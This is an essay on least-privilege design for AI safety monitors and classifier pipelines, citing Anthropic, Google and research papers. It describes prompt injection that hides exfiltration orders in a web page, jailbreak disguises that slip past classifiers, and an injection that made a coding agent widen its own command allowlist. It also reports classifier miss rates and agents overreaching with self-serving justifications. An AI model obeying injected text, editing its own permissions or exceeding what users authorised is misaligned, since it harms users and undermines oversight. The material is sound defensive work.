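# Least-privilege access control in AI safety monitors and classifier pipelines

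## The parts of a safety pipeline and the privileges they hold

A safety pipeline consists of the programs an operator places around an AI model to check the prompts it receives, the replies it writes and the actions it proposes. Some of these programs are AI models themselves, while others are a few dozen lines of ordinary code. Each needs some access to do its job, such as permission to read text or stop an email. Least-privilege access control means giving each program only the access it needs. Computer scientists worked out the principle in the 1970s for machines that many people shared. Engineers have published far less about applying it to the monitors around AI models, so anyone doing this has to draw on results from operating systems and AI agents.

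Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads web pages and sends email for its users, and six components guard it. Three of them are monitors, which read the assistant's traffic and return a verdict such as allow, review or block. An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the assistant starts work. An exchange classifier checks the assistant's reply together with the prompt that led to it. An action gate approves or refuses each tool call, which is a request by the assistant to do something outside the conversation, such as send an email. The other three components don't judge text. A decision service combines the verdicts into a single outcome, a log writer records what happened, and an account service can suspend a user. A mistake in any of these three can still do more lasting harm than one wrong verdict.

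### What each monitor judges

The simplest arrangement puts one classifier before the model and another after it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). The input classifier reads only the prompt, while the output classifier reads only the reply and returns nothing but a score.

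An input classifier reads only the prompt and an output classifier reads only the reply, so each can miss harm that lies in the other half. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question among the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, which left no harmful sentence for the input classifier to detect. Other attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", a code that an output classifier could not decipher without the prompt. An exchange classifier reads both the prompt and the reply. The paper's version scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens (word fragments) as the model writes it. It held up better against human attackers than the older pair of classifiers, but used about 50% more computation.

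That cost is one reason why a system uses several kinds of monitor. Checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. Their cheaper alternative is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal values instead of its text. A language model computes a list of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be those lists at one layer for a prompt of $n$ tokens. The simplest probe learns a set of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples and computes

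$$s=\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j+b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. If $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. The model has to compute the activations anyway in order to answer, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on one task, detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes, more elaborate than the formula above, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, and the findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. But existing probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the architecture, and none of the team's techniques did much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

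Operators can chain a cheap monitor to an expensive one. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues propose, the probe's result stands when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. The pair made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost, although the error bars are wide. Cunningham and colleagues use a lenient first stage that escalates anything suspicious, so a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. They designed the cascade to save money, but it also means that the large classifier at the second stage doesn't need to read the other 90% of conversations.

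None of these classifiers controls what an agent does. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, and its reply can be harmless even when one of its tool calls sends a private file to a stranger. The action gate receives each call before it runs. How well it can judge a call depends on what information the call contains. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that rules for browser agents become brittle when written at the level of clicks and keystrokes. A click at a certain point on the screen could mean almost anything, but if a call names a recipient, a subject and a body, the gate can check them against a rule.

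### Least privilege and privilege separation

The classic wording of the principle comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It adds that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have to examine only the few programs that hold it.

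In a safety pipeline, a privilege is anything a component may read, cause or retain. Examples include the account service's power to suspend users, the exchange classifier's access to private conversations, and a classifier's ability to keep prompts in a cache after classifying them.

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Besides least privilege, two of them apply directly to a gate. Fail-safe defaults means that access depends on explicit permission, so no answer counts as a refusal. A gate that lets an email through because a classifier timed out breaks this principle. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. If the assistant can call a tool without passing the gate, the gate's rules have no effect on that tool.

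Least privilege is hard to apply to a program that does many jobs, because the program needs the privileges for all of them. Privilege separation solves this by splitting the program. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) applied it to OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers. Before the change, the process that communicated with each incoming connection held superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, for as long as the connection lasted. A bug in how it handled network data could therefore give an attacker those rights.

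The new design runs two processes for each connection. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Before login, it runs under an otherwise unused identity, and its entire file system is an empty directory where it cannot create files. A privileged process does the few things that need special rights, and only on request. (Provos and colleagues call the privileged process the "monitor", but it is unrelated to AI monitors.) When the unprivileged process needs a digital signature, it requests one from the privileged process and never receives the signing key. The privileged process checks each request against a table of what is allowed at that stage of the login, and shuts down if the request isn't in the table.

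This arrangement limited the damage from vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that were still unknown when the developers implemented it. Its designers state that someone who takes over the unprivileged process can still attack its interface with the privileged process or tie up the machine's resources.

The email assistant's pipeline follows the same plan. It has six components, and the code that handles hostile text has no power to suspend accounts. If one program classified text, gated emails, wrote the log and suspended accounts, a bug in the code that parses incoming text would expose the power to suspend. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "separation of privilege" for a different idea, a lock that needs two keys, each held by a different party. An example would be a rule that an email is sent only if both the gate and the exchange classifier allow it.

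### Capabilities and the confused deputy

A component with modest privileges can still do harm if someone else can choose how it uses them. *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in the same directory and gave the compiler a licence to write files there.

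The company's billing records were also in that directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but Hardy argues that it became wrong when the engineers added the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority, so no break-in was needed. As a patch, Tymshare tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs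 soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The compiler's licence is an example of what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

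Hardy prefers a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT for its statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would pass in a capability to the file that should receive it. A user without the right to write to BILL has no capability to pass, so the attack cannot begin, and the compiler needs no list of forbidden names. A Unix file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file, is similar. In OpenSSH, the privileged process opens a terminal device and passes the open handle to the unprivileged process, which could not have opened the device itself.

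Hardy's confused deputy problem can easily arise in a safety pipeline. Suppose the log writer accepts a file name with each record and runs under an account that can write anywhere in the pipeline's directory. Someone who controls one of its callers could then name the gate's rule file as the log and replace the gate's rules. Giving the log writer only the capability to append to one log prevents this, because the caller can no longer choose the file.

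### Two ways a monitor can fail its owner

Text that a monitor reads can steer its verdict. Separately, an attacker can compromise the monitor's code and misuse its access.

Steering includes the disguises described above, which hide the harm. If the monitor is a language model, the attacker can also try prompt injection, which means placing text in untrusted data to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it examines as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. An attacker can therefore add a sentence to a web page telling any program that reads it to declare the page safe, and the model may comply.

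Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this weakness in agents comes from a useful ability. An agent has to take up new instructions as it works, for instance from a tool's documentation, so its designers cannot simply forbid it. They compare the problem to programs that load extra code while running, which security engineers have struggled with for a long time. They write about agents, and extending the point to monitors is an inference, though a short one, because a monitor built on a language model processes the same hostile text with the same kind of machinery. A monitor's designer has an easier problem in one respect, since the monitor's task stays the same from one request to the next and it never needs new instructions from the text it judges.

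Training the model to ignore such orders helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Security engineers try to identify a system's trusted components, the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and to keep them few and predictable. If one of those components is a language model, the guarantee becomes statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time; an attacker can search for inputs that it wrongly allows.

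Compromised code is the older kind of failure, and the one the OpenSSH developers had in mind. A parser bug or a tampered library lets an attacker run their own code inside the monitor's process. The attacker can then control the monitor's verdict, but the greater danger is that they also gain access to every conversation the process can read, every password it holds, and every service it can reach over the network.

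Least privilege helps much more against compromised code than against a steered classifier. It cannot correct a steered classifier's answer, but if the classifier can only output one of three words, a successful injection produces one wrong word, and the other monitors still run their own checks. When code is compromised, least privilege limits what the attacker gains. An attacker who takes over a classifier that reads one exchange at a time, with no stored history and no network connection, gains little.

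### Static restrictions and runtime checks

An operator can impose a limit before the system handles any request, or test each request as it arrives. Suppose the company starts the exchange classifier in a process that has no network connection. This is a static restriction. It holds whatever the text says, and an engineer can confirm it before launch by looking at the configuration. (In some programming languages the compiler can do similar work, by tracking which capabilities a piece of code may use.)

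The gate's test of an email's recipient is a runtime check. When the assistant proposes an email, the gate compares the address with the one the user gave in that request. Engineers could not have done this check in advance because nobody knew the address. The drawback is that the gate's code has to run correctly every time, on values that an attacker may have helped choose.

### One request through all six components

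A user named Dana asks the assistant to look up the check-in time on a hotel's web page and email it to her colleague Priya, whose address she includes. Someone has tampered with the page by adding white text on a white background. The text contains an order to send the user's five latest messages to an outside address, followed by a claim that the security team has already approved the transfer.

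The input classifier receives only Dana's prompt. The prompt describes an ordinary errand, so the classifier returns "allow". It cannot catch the order hidden in the page because the assistant has not fetched the page yet.

The assistant fetches the page, reads the check-in time and the hidden instruction, and proposes two emails. The action gate receives both proposals and the address that Dana gave. It returns "allow" for the email to Priya. It returns "block" for the other email, with a code for "recipient not named by the user", because that address appears nowhere in Dana's request. The note about the security team has no effect because this gate compares addresses and does not read the page. A gate that used a language model to read the page would also have had to avoid being misled by the note.

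The decision service receives the gate's two verdicts and applies a fixed rule that a single block stops an action. It therefore lets Priya's email go out and stops the other one.

The assistant then writes a reply telling Dana that check-in starts at three and that Priya has the details. The exchange classifier reads the reply with Dana's prompt and correctly returns "allow". It would have returned the same verdict if the five messages had been sent, because the reply doesn't mention them. The decision service releases the reply to Dana and passes a record containing a request number, the verdicts, the reason code and the time to the log writer, which appends it to its log.

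When the pipeline blocks an attempt to steal private mail from inside Dana's session, the decision service reports the block to the account service, along with Dana's account number and the gate's reason code. The account service suspends people only for codes that indicate misuse by the user, and this code does not, so Dana keeps her account. If the company had built the account service to count every block against the account where it occurred, anyone who could plant text on a web page could get the page's readers suspended. The account service would then be a confused deputy, using the company's authority over its customers on behalf of a stranger.

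## Listing what each component needs

An access inventory records what each component in a pipeline should receive and what it should be able to do, as decided before the pipeline is used. To compile one, engineers name the decision each component makes, list the evidence that decision requires and the effects the component must cause, and then remove all its other access.

Removing unneeded access is easy to put off, because a program runs just as well when it has permission to read files it never opens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measures of this excess. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, identities (the accounts that people and programs run under) used only 1% of their permissions. Of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers host code, 99.8% had more access than they needed. Neither figure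 covers safety pipelines, but monitors don't lose unused permissions automatically either.

### From 78 possible grants to 15

The inventory fits in a table whose layout comes from the access matrix, a model that Lampson (1971) used in *Protection* to describe how computers control access. In an access matrix, each row is a program, each column is something the program might use, and each cell lists the operations allowed. The email assistant's table instead has a column for each component and a row for each thing a component might use, and each cell needs only a yes or a blank.

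A component might read any of seven inputs:

- the user's message
- the text of fetched pages
- the model's reply
- the model's reasoning, meaning the working that some models write out before they answer
- the tool call
- the account's history of earlier blocks and warnings
- verdicts, which travel with a reason code, a request number and an account number

A component might also cause any of six effects: returning a verdict, stopping a reply (including holding back a tool call), appending to the log, reading the log, suspending an account and opening a network connection. Six components with thirteen possible grants each give a table of 78 cells. Every cell starts blank, and an engineer who wants to fill one has to say which decision would go wrong without that grant.

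The action gate needs three grants: to read the tool call, to read the user's message, and to return a verdict. It needs the call because it decides whether the call may run, and the user's message because its rule compares the recipient with the addresses the user gave. The cell for the fetched page stays blank. The page would explain why the assistant proposed a second email, but nothing on it could make an address that Dana never mentioned acceptable under this rule. The gate doesn't need permission to stop the call, because the decision service does that.

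The same questions determine what the other components need. The input classifier judges the prompt alone, so it needs one grant to read the prompt and another to return a verdict. The exchange classifier needs a third grant to read the reply. The decision service needs to read verdicts and stop replies, but it doesn't need to read the conversation. The log writer needs to receive verdicts and append them to the log. The account service needs to read verdicts and the account's history, and to suspend the account.

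| | Input classifier | Exchange classifier | Action gate | Decision service | Log writer | Account service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | | | | |
| User message | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Fetched page text | | | | | | |
| Model reply | | yes | | | | |
| Model reasoning | | | | | | |
| Tool call | | | yes | | | |
| Account history | | | | | | yes |
| Verdicts | | | | yes | yes | yes |
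| **Effects** | | | | | | |
| Return a verdict | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Stop a reply | | | | yes | | |
| Append to the log | | | | | yes | |
| Read the log | | | | | | |
| Suspend an account | | | | | | yes |
| Open a network connection | | | | | | |
| **Grants** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

None of the six components reads the log. Investigators read it under their own credentials. The log writer can only append, because if it could also read, a bug in it could expose every past record. None of the components opens a network connection either, since the assistant's email tool sends the emails and the components pass messages to one another over fixed channels on the company's own machines.

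The blank cells for fetched pages and model reasoning are the least certain part of the proposal. A monitor that reads more may detect more, so we may fill in some of these cells later based on evidence about detection.

A "yes" can also grant more access than a component needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents has to apply at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, which arguments it can pass and how much of a tool's output it gets back. By that standard, the gate's access to the user message is too broad, because it needs only the addresses in the message. The inventory should note this next to the cell.

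The total of 15 doesn't measure risk either, because the power to suspend people and the right to read one prompt each count as one. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights for an agent's permissions, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but a ranking like this helps a team decide which grants to argue about.

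### Keeping verdicts apart from their consequences

In the table, three components may return a verdict, but none may suspend an account. Suppose Dana asks which cleaning products she must never store together. The assistant answers correctly, but the exchange classifier misclassifies the conversation as a request for poison gas and returns "block" with a code for chemical weapons.

Under the table's grants, the classifier's verdict goes to the decision service, which stops the reply. The account service receives the code, looks up Dana's history and finds no blocks in three years. Its rule requires repeated blocks, so it does nothing, and Dana loses only one answer about bleach. If the classifier could suspend accounts, she would now be locked out of her email.

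Even a low error rate makes the difference large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless exchange in 1,000 and that an honest user has 600 exchanges a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in the month is

$$1-0.999^{600}\approx 0.45.$$

A classifier that could suspend accounts on its own verdict would lock out almost half of these users in the first month. If the account service waits for three blocks in a month, the figure drops to about 2.3%. That is still far too many people to suspend automatically, and false alarms are not independent in practice. A chemistry teacher who sets off one this week will probably ask about the same reagents next week. The account service therefore needs a better rule than a count, such as a warning followed by human review before any suspension.

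Account history belongs with the account service. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its grounds for banning an account, and a classifier that judges one exchange can't detect repetition. It could if it had the account history, but then a false block would enter the record and make another false block of the same user more likely.

Large services have more classifiers than the email assistant does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several at once, each detecting one type of harm, and it describes action against accounts separately. If ten classifiers could each suspend users, a mistake by any one of them could suspend someone wrongly.

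Someone who reviews an automated verdict before an account is suspended needs evidence beyond the signals that triggered it, such as what kind of customer the account belongs to. A reviewer who sees only those signals will tend to agree with them, and a review that merely confirms the verdict doesn't help much. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to the notice quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, automated systems had detected signals of policy violations and a team had then reviewed them. Belo's technology chief later wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that access was restored, with an apology, more than 15 hours after he first complained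 in public. The evidence the reviewers looked at is not public.

How much a suspension disables matters as much as what triggers it. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google disabled a developer's account in November 2026 and then called it "a mistake on our part". Google attributed the mistake to its hijacked-account detection systems and said the case was unrelated to AI use. Google says its standard approach to misuse of its AI products is to warn users and then disable only that product. Another developer in Sharma's report described a freeze on his payments account that also stopped his advertising income and YouTube earnings. An inventory can prevent a suspension from affecting other services in this way by splitting "suspend an account" into narrower powers. The email assistant's account service might then be able to switch off the assistant for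 Dana without affecting her mailbox.

Public figures give only a rough idea of how often suspensions go wrong. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals (Anthropic, 2026). These shares are not classifier error rates, because the bans include accounts from unsupported regions and breaches of the terms of service, and only about one ban in 29 was appealed. They do show that wrongful bans number in the tens of thousands even at a company that reviews appeals.

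### When the need varies or nobody knows it

The inventory assumes that engineers know in advance what a component needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an ordinary phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can pick permissions from a list and anyone can check them against the code. An agent's needs, however, depend on what the user just asked. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that page and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, but it has already read text that strangers wrote. Wiping its memory and starting again is safe but discards useful context. They consider it an open problem to adjust the permissions safely without wiping the memory.

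Monitors are more like the phone app than the agent. The exchange classifier does the same job for every user, so its column can stay fixed. The action gate's grant is also fixed, even though the permitted recipient changes with every request. The gate is always allowed to read the addresses in the user's message, and only the addresses vary.

Some monitors need more access only occasionally. For example, the exchange classifier may be able to judge most conversations from the prompt and reply but need the fetched page for a few of them. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme for agents that fits this situation. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit that its owner has set. The extra access expires after a fixed time. Frequent requests cost more, and if the demand persists, the owner considers changing the baseline. The organisation's security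 staff also define combinations of access that no agent may ever hold, regardless of what its owner allows.

One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that reaches outside or changes something. An agent may have two of the three but never all of them. The scheme raises the price of further access as an agent gets closer to the full set. If $\phi$ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has, the multiplier is

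$$s=\frac{1}{1-\phi},$$

so holding one of the three properties gives 1.5 and holding two gives 3. The system refuses the third outright. Properties also stick for the rest of the session, because an agent that gives up its access to a file may still remember what was in it.

Parkinson and colleagues present this as a research proposal and leave open how well it works in practice, but the forbidden combination is still useful for checking the table. The exchange classifier already has two of the properties because it reads untrusted and private text, and the power to suspend accounts would give it the third. The account service has sensitive data and can make changes, but it never reads text from users or web pages.

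For monitors, the company can supply extra evidence more simply by adding a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the reply and the page. As in the cascades described earlier, a fixed rule sends it only the conversations that the exchange classifier marks "review". The exchange classifier doesn't have to request more access itself, which would be unreliable after it has read hostile text, since the text may have instructed it to ask. The new classifier gets its own column of thirteen cells, and the exchange classifier's grants don't change.

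If nobody knows whether a component needs an input, the team can withhold it during a trial and count what goes wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks a restriction prevents. A team that counted only prevented attacks wouldn't notice if a gate also blocked half of all legitimate emails.

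### Who writes the policy

Developers write the policy for phone apps, and administrators often write it for company computers. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent may have neither, only a user who describes a task in plain language and may know nothing about security. Asking that user to approve each request is a weak substitute for a written policy. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

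A safety pipeline has a further reason not to let its users set the policy, because some of them are the people it guards against. The gate should use what Dana says about whom she wants to email, but she shouldn't be able to exempt her conversations from the exchange classifier. The operator has to write the table. Ideally, the engineers who build a component propose its grants and someone else approves them, since the builders have a strong incentive to ask for slightly more access than the component needs.

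Several companies may have to cooperate on the list. If the operator buys a classifier from a model developer and runs it on a cloud provider's machines, the developer knows what evidence the classifier requires, the operator knows which accounts and tools it will sit beside, and the cloud provider isolates it from everything else. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends defining roles for agents, each with pre-approved permissions that auditors can check. Roles also save work in a pipeline, because a new classifier for a different harm can reuse the exchange classifier's grants, and the team only has to justify any additional permissions.

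Language models could help with the drafting. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest policy assistants that question a user about gaps in a request. They also describe Progent, a system that controls an agent's tool calls with rules written by a person or a language model. In one set of tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. Those tests involved agents, so they are weak evidence about monitors, but the way Progent changes permissions would suit monitors well. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. Widening needs the extra check because a mistake there can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, whereas people notice when a mistaken narrowing interrupts work. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a similar approach to data, in which a filter gives each sub-agent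 only what its task requires and asks a person before releasing more.

Components must not be able to edit the policy that governs them. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could change its own settings file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack that used injected text to make Amp add commands to the list it could run without asking, after which it ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. None of the table's 78 cells grants permission to change the table, and the file that stores it should be read-only to all six components. Changes should go through a person outside the pipeline, who records the reason for each new grant. Engineers also have to test whether the running system matches the file, because a connection may have been left open even where the table grants no access.

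## Choosing what each monitor may read

The inventory left the rows for fetched pages and model reasoning blank because none of the six components clearly needed them to make a decision. Suppose Dana now asks the assistant to send a signed contract to the address on a supplier's website. Her message contains no address, so the action gate blocks a legitimate email. If the gate could read the supplier's page, it could confirm that the address appears there, but anyone able to edit the page could then add text to the gate's input. Each extra input gives a monitor more evidence, but also more text that may mislead it.

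Anthropic has made opposite choices about this trade-off in two products. It hides most of the conversation from the monitor in its coding agent, but it expanded what the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about weapons can read. Both choices appear to have improved detection. The difference makes sense given what each monitor decides and who wrote the text it might read.

### An action gate that ignores the agent's explanations

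Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It can ask the user to approve each risky command, but users approve nearly all of them. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a second language model, acts as an action gate and approves or blocks commands instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what this classifier reads and why.

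File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, since reads change nothing and the user can review and undo the edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder need the classifier's approval. For each of these, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's messages, the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, and everything the tools returned.

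If the classifier reads tool results, which contain text written by strangers, a prompt injection in a web page could target it directly. The agent's own messages could also mislead the classifier. An agent that has misunderstood its task will write a justification to match, for example that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier or that a server certainly belongs to the user, and a classifier that reads this justification may accept it.

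The removal often takes away nothing the classifier needs. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. It does lose provenance, which is information about where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it, a limitation Anthropic accepts.

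Anthropic also tried putting the agent's messages and the tool results back in, and the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions, in which an agent does more than the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. When the classifier read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the effects is unknown. The comparisons still show that extra text can make a monitor worse even when nobody is attacking it.

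### How often the narrow view fails

The auto-mode classifier works in two stages that read the same text. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons at length and can overturn the block. Anthropic tested both on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real overreaching actions, and on artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Artificial data theft missed (1,000) |
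|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were misses, and the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier already had the user's words and interpreted them too broadly, so more input would probably not have fixed these errors.

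A later study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

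That is good evidence against relying on habitual clicking, but weaker evidence about views, because the study didn't vary what the classifier read. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which they might have guarded more carefully. The 11% miss rate doesn't supersede the earlier 17%, because the study used blatant commands, while the 52 real cases often depended on what a user had meant.

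Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off, so the test could show almost nothing about what the classifier adds.

### Adding facts without adding arguments

Anthropic has since let the classifier read more, while taking care about where the new input comes from. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access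 to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

An ordinary program can look up whether a repository is public and pass the answer to the classifier. Neither the agent nor a web page chooses the wording of that answer, so the classifier gets more evidence without giving anyone a chance to persuade it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

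The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. That input is riskier, because anyone who can edit the file can address the classifier. An operator should therefore protect it as carefully as a policy file. (This list of inputs applies to checks that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.)

Sometimes the classifier needs a fact that no program supplies. For example, a command may delete a folder identified only by a variable whose value isn't in the text the classifier reads. The classifier then blocks the command, and the agent can try again with the full path written out. This makes the agent requesting permission responsible for supplying the missing information, so the classifier doesn't need broader read access.

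A monitor can also lose information it needs by accident. If a user tells Claude Code not to push code to a shared server, the classifier enforces that limit by rereading the message at every check. In a long session, Claude Code condenses the conversation to save space, which can remove the message, and the classifier then stops enforcing the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

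A monitor can also attribute text to the wrong author. When Claude Code's main agent hands part of a job to a subagent, its instructions take the place of the user's messages, so a classifier watching the subagent would treat them as the user's instructions. Claude Code avoids this by checking the task at the handover, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

### Chrome's critic reads less still

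Google faced a similar problem with the agent in its Chrome browser. The planning model has to read web pages, and any page could contain text meant to redirect it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the planner proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but argues that its job is also simpler because it only approves or rejects actions.

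Metadata is a narrower input than what Claude Code's classifier receives. A shell command can contain an entire program, and the classifier has to read all of it, including any text the agent chose to include. A short description of a click or a purchase leaves less room for persuasive text, although a web page can still influence which action the planner proposes.

Both companies use a separate monitor to read hostile text. In Chrome, a classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planner works, and can block actions based on a page it flags. In Claude Code, a probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to suspicious ones. Neither monitor can approve an action. If a page fools one of them, the attacker's action must still pass a check by a model that never read the page.

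Parker reports no error rates for the critic, so nobody outside Google can tell how many bad actions get through. The design shows only that Google considered metadata sufficient.

### When the prompt explains the reply

The classifiers that guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons worked better when they could read more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes part of the older system's weakness to its use of separate classifiers for input and output, which the disguises described earlier exploited.

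Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier and paid people to break both systems. Each attacker had to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

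The counts are small, so the rates need intervals. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and rarely, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For $k$ vulnerabilities, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from $\lambda_L$ to $\lambda_U$, where

$$\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda_L}\lambda_L^{\,i}}{i!}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-\lambda_U}\lambda_U^{\,i}}{i!}=0.025.$$

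For 13 vulnerabilities this gives 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing by the number of queries turns the result into a rate.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
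| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

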